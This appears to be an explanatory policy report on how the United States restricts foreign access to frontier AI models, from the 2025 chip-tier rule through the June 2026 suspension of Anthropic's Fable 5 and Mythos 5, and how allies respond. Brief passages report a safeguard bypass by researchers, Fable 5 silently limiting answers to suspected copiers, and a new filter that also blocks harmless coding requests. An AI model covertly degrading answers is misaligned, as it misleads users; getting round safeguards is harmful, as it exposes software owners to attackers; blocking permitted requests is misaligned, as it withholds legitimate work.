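# How restricting access to AI models by country affects alliances and international AI standards

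## What is a conditional model-access regime?

A conditional model-access regime is a set of rules that makes access to an AI model depend on who or where the user is. People, companies or countries that count as trusted get the model, while others get a weaker version, later access or nothing. Governments have restricted exports of weapons, machine tools and computer chips on similar grounds for decades. Controls on AI models are newer, and the main examples come from the United States. A 2025 rule sorted countries into three tiers, but Washington dropped it before companies had to comply. An order in June 2026 cut foreigners off from two models made by the American company Anthropic.

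Governments usually restrict foreign access to AI models for security reasons. A model that can find software flaws for a bank's defenders can also find them for an attacker. But the foreigners who lose access include allies, whose support a government needs when countries negotiate rules for AI. Restricting the best models might reduce its influence over those rules, or might increase it, since partners may make large concessions to keep their access.

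### Why some models have an off switch

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. That standard rises over time, as the Center for American Progress notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. The think tank considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the clear leaders, and says Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models.

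Training such a model produces an enormous set of numbers called weights. CSIS (2025), another Washington think tank, explains that these weights encode what the model has learned. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

Most people who use the leading American models never hold the weights. They use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers. All their requests go through those servers, so the provider can refuse any of them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke a user's access or discontinue the model. The June order showed how quickly a provider can cut off access. The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government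 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company disabled both models for every customer that same day.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, and the developer cannot then cut off access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such releases as one-directional, because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are out. The 2025 US rule accommodated this limit by leaving out open-weight models, as the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) explains, and by setting the threshold for controlled closed models to rise as open ones improved.

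A downloaded copy has drawbacks too. Its owner has no right to the next version. A host can fix a flaw for all its users at once, but people running their own copies have to install the fix themselves, and Tse and colleagues see no guarantee that they will. The largest open models also take a lot of hardware and skill to run. A company that lacks either will probably rent the model from a cloud firm and so depend on a host again, though it can switch to another cloud firm.

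### Four ways to sort users

Sorting by country is the bluntest method. The 2025 US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion gave eighteen allies nearly free access to American AI chips, set limits for most of the world and shut out adversaries such as China. Its controls covered advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the official summary from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. They affected where powerful models could be trained or stored more than who could query them. The bureau later told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

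Other schemes approve organisations one at a time. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, selected partners use the company's Mythos models for defensive cybersecurity. Such schemes can still divide organisations by country. When the government let Mythos 5 return on 26 June 2026, a set of US organisations regained access first. Four days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the company was still working with officials on access for the wider group of domestic and international partners.

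The June order restricted access by nationality. It covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under its terms, a French engineer in San Francisco would lose access but an American in Paris would keep it. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for Americans too. Checking logins would not have been enough in any case. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned its clients that foreign staff can also reach a model indirectly, through office tools or automated agents that send it requests in the background.

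A provider can also give users different versions of a model, or give them access at different times. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models in the June order, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The public got Fable 5, which has automatic filters that block risky cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older, less capable model. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. OpenAI staggered access to GPT-5.6 by organisation. Around 20 companies had a preview from 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and general release was set for 9 July.

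None of this yet gave different countries different versions of a model. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts this will happen and calls it capability tiering. The United States might keep the strongest systems at home while allies receive versions that arrive late, are monitored more closely or do less. The essay compares this with American defence exports, where allies have sometimes received highly capable but more controlled alternatives to the best equipment. A fighter aircraft stays largely as delivered, but the provider of a hosted model can keep changing what it does for a given customer for as long as the customer uses it.

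### Who draws the line

The US Commerce Department issued an order under export law on 12 June. Such an order binds a company whether or not it agrees. Anthropic complied, but called the security finding narrow and argued that the process was neither transparent nor fair. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had applied export controls to a particular frontier model.

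A government can also ask a company to restrict access. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Accounts differ on how free the company was to refuse. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the list of preview partners with the government, while Axios reported that the government had approved them. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that any permission was "required or granted" and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress considers the arrangement voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's products off the market. That is an inference about OpenAI's motive, but the timing makes it reasonable. OpenAI also said it did not want the practice to become the long-term default.

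Companies also set their own terms. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that OpenAI was already releasing its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019. Some terms are hidden from the people they affect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports that Anthropic apologised on 11 June, one day before the export order, after it emerged that Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users the company suspected of trying to copy its technology. The usual method of copying is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

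It has since become less clear whether companies or the government decide who gets access. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a July CNBC report, cites two unnamed people who said the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had made that choice. The White House again denied giving approvals.

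A foreign government that is denied access to a model may not know whom to ask for it. If the company's own terms exclude the government's agencies, it can negotiate with the company, but if an export order excludes them, it has to go to Washington. If the company restricted access after an informal request from Washington, each can say the other is responsible. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse excluded countries have. The United States has not publicly answered these questions. The administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier models in August but had still not released it by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), published at that time, lists whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments as one of the unknowns.

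### What there is to influence

"AI rules" covers several different things, and a country can be strong in one and weak in another.

A formal standard is a technical specification that a recognised standards body adopts through its own procedure. One example is IEC/ISO 31010, a general international standard on managing risk that AI developers can apply. Tse and colleagues draw on it to set out how to identify the dangers of an open-weight release. National bodies, such as China's TC260, also work on standards.

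A de facto standard needs no such body, because it is a format, interface or practice that becomes the norm when most people use it. One may be forming around jailbreaks, the techniques that get past a model's safeguards. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack that capability covers, how little effort an attack then takes and how easily someone else could find the jailbreak. If most developers end up using the scale, it will be a de facto standard. The four named drafters are all American.

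An AI norm is a shared expectation about how people should build or use AI, whether or not it is law. One norm is that developers should test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and say in advance what they will do if they find any. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the voluntary frameworks of a dozen developers, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The frameworks differ widely in scope and thresholds, and outsiders have so far done little to check compliance.

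A deployment standard is a requirement that a model or its operator must meet before or during use. The EU AI Act places safety duties on the providers of general-purpose models, and a 2025 code of practice specifies these duties for the most advanced models, covering evaluations, information security and the reporting of serious incidents. A California law, SB 53, sets transparency requirements for developers' safety frameworks, so part of a once-voluntary norm is now a legal duty there.

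### The claim in four links

The argument that restricting access costs a country influence is a causal chain:

1. Access to a country's models becomes conditional.
2. Partners see a risk of losing access they rely on.
3. They adopt other systems, whether Chinese, open-weight or home-grown.
4. The restricting country loses influence over norms, standards and deployment rules.

Within days of the three-tier rule, The Diplomat (2025) predicted that it might have the opposite of its intended effect. American chip and cloud companies argued that it would hand most of the world market to Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. RUSI argued similarly about models after the June order, expecting exclusion to push other countries towards open weights and sovereign AI (systems they can keep using without another government's consent).

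Each link can fail separately. Washington dropped the 2025 rule before companies had to comply, so that scheme barely got past the first link. The June order lasted 18 days and left Anthropic's other models available, and a partner could take it for a blunder rather than a warning. A partner that sees a risk may still have no better alternative. Chicago Policy Review argues that Europe would only replace its dependence on the United States with a deeper dependence on China, so it will bargain for firmer access rights while rebuilding some capacity at home. Governments also back other systems for their own reasons. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February 2026, four months before the cut-off, although RUSI cites it as an example of the turn away from restricted systems. The fourth link can fail because supplying the models is not the only way to shape the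 rules. The European Union wrote some of the first deployment standards while American companies led the field.

Some analysts argue instead that conditional access binds partners more closely. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes the 2025 rule as restricting everyone first and then granting exemptions, which gives Washington the leverage to make data-centre operators track and report where their chips and closed model weights are. One precedent is G42, an Emirati technology company that wanted Nvidia chips. After months of negotiation, it divested from Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

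That deal is good evidence that conditions can work, but it was about chips. US officials believed that China had few advanced chips to spare for export, so a buyer that refused American terms had no obvious second supplier. Models are easier to replace, at least below the frontier, because anyone can download a Chinese open-weight one. A Chicago Policy Review article proposes that Washington offer allies guaranteed access in return for common security standards and incident reporting. It predicts that American leverage will last only while Chinese models trail far behind American ones and partners believe the terms will hold.

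## How has the United States sorted countries and companies by trust?

In January 2025 the US government published a list of eighteen countries that it trusted with its most advanced AI chips and models. In June 2026 a different administration barred all foreigners from two models, including citizens of those eighteen countries, and then let some users back in by private letter. The government's main concern had shifted from where chips and weights were to who could send a request to a particular model.

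### What the 2025 rule controlled

A country can get its own frontier model by training one, which takes a very large number of advanced chips, or by obtaining the weights of an existing one. The AI diffusion rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), covered both routes. It required a licence to send advanced chips or controlled weights to any buyer in any country, with some exceptions. Officials made the requirement worldwide because Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and because a thief can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly.

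The control on weights covered only closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It exempted companies based in the United States and its listed partners.

The bureau accepted that too much control would have drawbacks. Foreign firms might find uses for AI that American firms would miss, and American developers needed data centres abroad to serve customers there. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule as a compromise between three aims: keeping control of powerful systems, promoting American products, and using access as leverage over undecided countries. Most of the rule's complexity came from pursuing all three at once.

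### Eighteen partners, a large middle and an embargoed group

Six of the eighteen countries in the top tier were outside Europe: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and Canada. The rest were the United Kingdom, Norway, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The bureau said it chose these countries because their governments had measures to stop advanced technology from reaching adversaries and their firms were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests.

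Companies in these places could generally buy advanced chips without a licence. They had to certify that they would neither pass the chips on to outsiders nor rent outsiders enough computing power to train a controlled model. A buyer's parent company also had to have its headquarters in one of these places, so an Indian company's data centre in Germany would not have qualified for the exception.

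The least trusted countries were those under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's summary, describes a ban on exporting any advanced chips to them. The rule left this earlier ban in place.

Everyone else was in the middle. A buyer there had several ways to get chips, each with its own ceiling. The rule measured chips by total processing power, which Carnegie converts into Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of the time. The same conversion gives these approximate limits:

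| Route for a middle-tier buyer | Limit, in H100 chips | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 1,700 a year for each buyer | Buyer certifies that it is under the limit |
| Ordinary licences | 50,000 for the whole country through 2027 | Application backed by a firm purchase order |
| Licences after government assurances | Up to 100,000 for the whole country through 2027 | Government commits to protecting the chips |
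| National validated end user | 40,000 per company in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | Vetting by US agencies and strict data-centre security |

Suppose an Indian company wanted 10,000 chips in 2026, far too many for the small-order exception. It could apply for a licence and compete with other Indian buyers for the country's 50,000 chips, or become a validated end user, a company the US government had vetted to run data centres. Validated companies had their own ceilings, so their chips did not count against the country's total.

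For that status, BIS required compliance with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for unclassified cloud services, and checks on ownership, suppliers and staff. Applicants also had to disclose business with governments or armed forces in the embargoed countries. Even then, BIS set the ceilings about twelve months behind the computing power it expected a frontier model to need. Middle-tier countries could build a good deal of AI under these limits, but Washington intended them to stay roughly one generation behind.

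Large cloud companies from the top tier could also get a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed group. They could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A middle-tier country could therefore host a lot of computing power, as long as a company from a top-tier country owned it.

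These conditions are the clearest American example of using access to spread standards. A data centre operator in Brazil or Kenya would have adopted a US government security standard to get chips, without a treaty or a standards body. It is hard to know how many would have accepted these terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) has a space for listing countries that had given assurances and earned the higher limit, and it is empty. But the rule was in place for only four months, so the empty list is weak evidence about demand. The Biden administration helped broker the G42 deal but never reached a broader agreement with the Emirati government.

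The list also caused offence. Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and India were all in the middle tier. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members made the top one, so the rule divided the EU's single market. Carnegie also criticised the rule because it let middle-tier countries negotiate a higher limit but never mentioned promotion to the top tier, so even a government that met every American demand would have stayed in the middle tier. Carnegie recommended admitting the whole EU to the top tier and telling other governments that they could bargain for better status.

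### Remote use stayed open

The diffusion rule limited who could receive a model's weights, but the bureau expected people worldwide to keep using even the most advanced models through apps and programming interfaces, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". A bank in Warsaw, for example, could send requests to the best American model but could not receive a copy of its weights, because only companies based in the top tier could.

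The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* contains a "red flag" (a warning sign that exporters must investigate) for cloud companies that rent out computing power to train a controlled model for a customer based outside the listed countries. The bureau worried that the customer would end up with the weights. Renting a finished model by the request did not carry this risk because the weights stayed on the provider's servers.

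Under the 2025 rule, most countries could use American AI models but not possess them. Middle-tier countries remained dependent on American providers, but the rule gave Washington no new power to cut off their day-to-day use of a model. The June 2026 order cut off day-to-day use in both middle-tier and top-tier countries.

### A withdrawal by press release

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the department said the rule would have stifled innovation, loaded companies with paperwork and damaged relations with other countries. The protests from India and Israel gave the last complaint some basis. Commerce promised a replacement rule and a "bold, inclusive strategy", and on the same day it tightened other chip controls.

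A year later the department had told its staff not to enforce the rule but still had not formally repealed it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine that decision. On 12 May 2026 the office concluded that the instruction was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised clients that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect and that they should keep checking their exports against it, because the government has five years to bring a case. The online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) still includes the exception for the eighteen partners, under the title *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*.

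So the three tiers are not being enforced, but a later administration could probably start enforcing them again unless Commerce repeals them first. For a foreign buyer, the more practical lesson is that such rules may not last. A press release was enough to set aside a rule that ran to many pages of the *Federal Register*, was open to public comment and set limits three years ahead.

### Selling the full stack

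A few days before the withdrawal, Carnegie had outlined four options for the administration: keep some version of the tiers, try to keep nearly all advanced AI in the United States, drop the controls and sell freely, or trade chips for concessions one country at a time. The next major step favoured selling. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which required the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program.

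The "stack" means all the layers that a working AI service needs: chips and servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and finished applications for fields such as health care or farming. Under the order, groups of companies propose packages that cover the whole stack and name the countries or regions they want to sell to. The government picks the packages it likes best and supports them with diplomacy and financing such as loans and guarantees. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

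The programme also sorts countries, though more gently than the diffusion rule did, because it doesn't publish a list placing some of them in a second tier. A country joins when an American consortium wants to do business there and officials approve the plan, so a country cannot take part if no consortium sees a market in it.

The order required packages to comply with US export controls but gave customers no assurance about what those controls would be in future, a gap that mattered a year later. A country that buys the full stack depends on American suppliers at every layer, including the models, which a provider can switch off remotely. The programme therefore encouraged partners to rely more on American models without reducing the risk of losing them.

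### Project Glasswing: a company chooses first

A company began the next round of sorting. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of technology and security firms a preview of Claude Mythos, a model it considered too risky to release because it could help hackers. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners: the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, and the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud division. All eleven are American. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits.

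Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations, chosen by how much damage a breach of their software could cause. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The organisations were based in more than 15 countries, which the announcement did not name, and worked in sectors including power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

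By early June, Anthropic, a private company, was running something like a trusted-partner programme across more than 15 countries. It had consulted the US government about the expansion, but no law required it to. It did not exclude partners because of their nationality, and it planned to expand further in the United States and overseas. According to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), still no European bank had access to Mythos in mid-June, although an American bank had been among the first partners. The EU was seeking access to study the model.

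### Executive Order 14409

On the day that Anthropic expanded Glasswing, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a system for reviewing powerful models. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The government develops a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations.
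2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can volunteer such a model for government use for up to 30 days before giving it to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early.

General release would presumably come after that, so the order gives access to the US government first, trusted partners second and other users last. A country's place in this sequence depends on whether any of its organisations count as trusted partners, but the order does not define the term or mention allies. The beneficiaries it names are domestic, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members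 of Congress, gives critical infrastructure companies as its example of a partner.

An outsider would struggle to find out why a model or a partner had qualified, because the test is classified and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. The scheme is also voluntary, and the research service points out that it will have gaps on the American side if big developers stay out or if the government defines "covered" too narrowly.

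The order's sentence against mandatory licensing limits only what the section on frontier models authorises. Export law is a separate power, which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The letter barring foreign nationals from both arrived on the evening of Friday 12 June, and a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and had the model point out software flaws. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese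 company Moonshot AI.

The order treated all foreigners alike. On 12 June British and Chinese citizens had the same status, although the 2025 rule had put their countries at opposite ends of the scale. British users got no exemption, even though the UK's AI Security Institute, among others, had worked with Anthropic in the weeks before the launch to look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards.

HSF Kramer notes that the order came even though Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model and worked with it to reduce the risks. The firm also sees the export-control bureau relying more on tools aimed at single companies, such as the "is informed" letter. The bureau uses these letters to notify a particular exporter that a particular product now needs a licence. It can issue one in a day, without a public draft or comment period, and reverse it just as quickly. HSF Kramer concludes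 that this makes the requirements more volatile.

Customers had few ways to respond. Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government, arguing that losing access had significantly hurt its business. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and HSF Kramer thinks other companies may find this faster than suing. Affected foreign customers don't have that option because they have nothing the Commerce Department wants.

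During those weeks, Anthropic revised its privacy policy so that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order. In June it had to switch the models off for Americans too, and the disruption at home gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. A provider that knows its users' nationalities could cut off only foreigners, so the next such order would disrupt Americans much less and might last longer.

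### The idea of "trusted partners" at the G7

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian in France a few days after the cut-off. Reuters, citing three unnamed diplomats, reported that delegates at the opening dinner discussed giving a limited number of trusted partners access to American frontier models and an exemption from the ban on foreigners. They discussed this with American officials, mainly the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. Another expected no public statement about the proposal.

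If countries were the partners, something like the top tier of 2025 would return for hosted models, and governments could negotiate over their status and lose it. If companies were the partners, a French bank might have access while the French government did not, and the bank's position would depend on its dealings with Anthropic and with Washington. Company status is also harder to convert into diplomatic influence, because a bank can promise only to follow a safety standard in return for access, while a government can promise to adopt one for its country.

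CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reported that a Commerce Department letter seen by Reuters also used the term "trusted partners" for the US organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The term had now been applied to infrastructure operators in the June executive order, allied countries or companies at Evian, and approved American organisations in the letter. A foreign government seeking that status would have had trouble telling which group it was asking to join.

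### How the controls ended

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and that Lutnick confirmed it publicly. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

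Anthropic published its commitments. It will give designated government partners earlier access to models that clearly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with staff available to help test them. The company will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and share its reports on attackers with them before publication. It will also give the government significant computing power for testing and research, and work with other developers towards a shared voluntary security standard.

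All of these are obligations to the United States. G7 governments had raised the cut-off with Lutnick, but nothing in the published terms gives them early access, notice of a future suspension or a say in the tests. Their citizens also got back a slightly different product, because Anthropic had trained a new filter to satisfy US officials. The filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but Anthropic admitted that it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

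Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners in April, when no licence was required. By July, again no licence was required, but officials were involved in deciding who would get access next. This suggests the order changed the relationship between Anthropic and the government for longer than the eighteen days it was in force.

### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

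OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a milder version of the same process, this time without an order from Commerce. Its limited preview began on the day of the Mythos letter. The arrangement resembled the one in Executive Order 14409, with early access for a small group that the government knew about, but agencies had not yet written the procedures for that system, which were due by 1 August.

This makes the GPT-5.6 case harder for a foreign government to interpret than the Anthropic one. A foreign company left out of the preview could not tell whether OpenAI had too few places, had commercial reasons, or was following the government's wishes. General release was due within two weeks, so these companies lost little in practice. A longer delay for a more capable model would matter more, especially to foreign banks and utilities that need to find their own software flaws before attackers do.

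The August framework was still unpublished in mid-October and did not settle these doubts. Conner pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covered or even who was allowed to see it.

Schemes that sort countries and companies by trust are hard to apply to open-weight models, because anyone can download the models once they are released. The June executive order does not mention open-weight models. It relies mainly on giving chosen partners early access, which works only while the model can be withheld from everyone else. A developer could show an open-weight model to the government for 30 days before release, but after that the list of partners would serve no purpose. The diffusion rule avoided this problem by exempting open weights.

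### Where foreign users stand

For ordinary use, foreigners have roughly the same access to American models as they had before June, and a company in Warsaw or Nairobi can buy a very capable one. By November 2026 Anthropic was selling a successor model to individuals and businesses, directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for the previous version.

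Under the settlement that Anthropic described at the end of June, a foreign organisation could use the best models for cybersecurity only if the company selected it and, in practice, US officials did not object. Glasswing had a stated test, the harm that a successful attack would do, but the officials published no test for their decisions. Foreign governments also had no assurance about the public models, because Commerce kept the power it had used on 12 June and did not publicly explain when it would use it again.

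Separate rules apply to chips. The older controls on embargoed countries still apply, the 2025 tiers have not been repealed but are not enforced, and the exports programme offers help to selected buyers. A country can therefore be welcome to buy American data centres without knowing whether the United States trusts it with the models that run in them.

### Published lists and private letters

The 2025 rule sorted countries publicly and in advance. The 2026 decisions concerned two named models from one company and a third from another, and officials made them within days, mostly in private. In early 2025, for example, a Polish bank could look up Poland's place in the middle tier, work out how many chips it could buy, and know that the rule did not restrict its use of hosted models. In June 2026, the bank lost access to Fable 5 overnight and regained it eighteen days later, and it could not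 have looked up the reason for either change.

Case-by-case decisions have advantages for the government that makes them. Officials can respond to what a particular model can do and change their minds within two weeks, whereas a country list restricts everything above a threshold, whether or not it is dangerous. They also avoid publicly ranking Poland and Israel below Spain. A published list makes status an issue in relations with every country ranked lower, and some of the anger at the diffusion rule was more about status than chips, since most middle-tier countries would have struggled to use their full allowance.

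The published rule was not much more dependable in the end. Partners could read it, but it lasted four months, and an ally that had made plans based on its place in the top tier would have lost the basis for them. Publishing the rule did let governments and companies object to specific limits or propose changes. Carnegie, for example, advised cutting the small-order exception from 1,700 chips to 300 and admitting the rest of the EU to the top tier. In 2026 critics could complain about the secrecy, but they had no published text to propose changes to.

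The two approaches also put pressure on different parties. Under the diffusion rule, foreign governments and data-centre owners had to change their behaviour to get more chips, so American security standards would have spread with the hardware. In June 2026, Washington instead got Anthropic, an American developer, to accept its terms within three weeks. No ally had to adopt a testing standard, report incidents or drop a Chinese supplier to get Fable back, and Washington won no commitment from any other country on how to build or deploy AI. A trusted-partner scheme for countries might have secured such commitments if the talks at Evian had led to published terms.

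Deciding case by case also takes a lot of work. Carnegie warned in 2025 that a policy of separate deals would require more negotiations than the Commerce and State Departments had the staff to handle. In June 2026 the government was dealing with two developers, and settling with one took more than two weeks of close attention from senior officials. Anthropic predicted that month that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. The Commerce Department would find it much harder to restrict companies outside the United States by sending them a letter.

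## How do governments respond when access becomes uncertain?

A government that relies on an American AI model now has to plan for losing it at short notice. It could switch to another supplier immediately, but the best alternative may be clearly worse. Governments have mostly hedged by continuing to use American systems while preparing a fallback. How much sense this makes depends on how much better the restricted model is, how likely a sudden cut-off is, and how much harm it would do.

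### A break-even risk

In this purely illustrative model, *g* is the yearly advantage of the restricted model over the best alternative, *L* is the loss if access ends suddenly, and *p* is the chance of that in any one year. The user gains *g* in a normal year, but gets no advantage and loses *L* in a year when access is cut off. The average result is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*, which is positive as long as *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *L*).

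Suppose a ministry gains 20 a year from the restricted model (in millions of dollars, say) and would lose 40 if it had to switch suddenly. The break-even risk is 20/(20 + 40), or 33 percent. It falls if the ministry builds the model into more of its services, and falls again if the alternatives catch up:

| Situation | g | L | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use the model but can switch fairly easily | 20 | 40 | 33% |
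| Important services run on the model | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Important services run on it, and alternatives are nearly as good | 5 | 180 | 2.7% |

A 2.7 percent yearly risk of a cut-off means about one every 37 years, so even a supplier with a good record can be too risky once its lead has shrunk.

A standby system, such as an open-weight model that the ministry has already installed and tested, reduces the loss when access ends (*L*) but not the yearly risk that it ends (*p*). If the standby cuts *L* from 180 to 40, it saves 140 whenever access ends. At a yearly risk of 10 percent, that saving averages 14 a year, so the ministry should pay up to that much for the standby. Without it, relying on the restricted model at that risk brings no net gain.

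Governments cannot confidently estimate *p*, the probability of a cutoff. Washington has cut foreigners off from frontier models once, for 18 days, and has not said when it would do so again. One official could reasonably guess 2 percent and another 20 percent. The standby system is worth 2.8 a year at 2 percent and 28 at 20 percent, so two sensible governments could make opposite choices about it.

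The model also leaves out a lot, including alliances and security. It treats the choice as a purchase, but many of the buyers are American allies. A government that depends on US troops may keep an unreliable AI model, or avoid a Chinese one, for reasons unrelated to *g* or *L*. An alternative may also have hidden security flaws, and a country that loses a cyber-defence model becomes easier to attack while it looks for a replacement.

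Each buyer in the model also chooses independently. If dozens of governments pay for the same alternative, it will probably improve, which lowers *g* for everyone and gives more governments a reason to switch. Washington might respond to the lost customers by promising steadier access, which would lower *p* and bring some of them back. The formula doesn't show which effect would be larger.

Governments have responded in four ways: bargaining with the supplier, building their own models, adopting open-weight models and pooling resources with other countries. They bargain mainly to lower the probability of losing access (*p*), while the other three responses mostly lower the loss if that happens (*L*).

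### Bargaining for better terms

European leaders began by asking for access. The National reported that at the G7 summit in Evian, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that sharing the best models was in both sides' interest. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he hoped for close coordination with Washington and that Europe needed to catch up. A few days later, Chandler (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* that Britain and the EU were lobbying for exemptions from the June order.

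France's president, Emmanuel Macron, also spoke with Xi Jinping before the summit. *'Making China the elephant in the room'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Matt Pearl of CSIS, who saw this as an attempt to gain leverage by reminding Washington that France could work with other countries. There is little sign that it worked. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, reported that Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, pitched the "trusted partners" idea at the summit, but RUSI reported that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

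The EU's talks with Anthropic itself got further, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos by 10 September. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports five months of negotiations, so they began around April, when Anthropic first showed the model to selected American firms. ENISA is testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), and is also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

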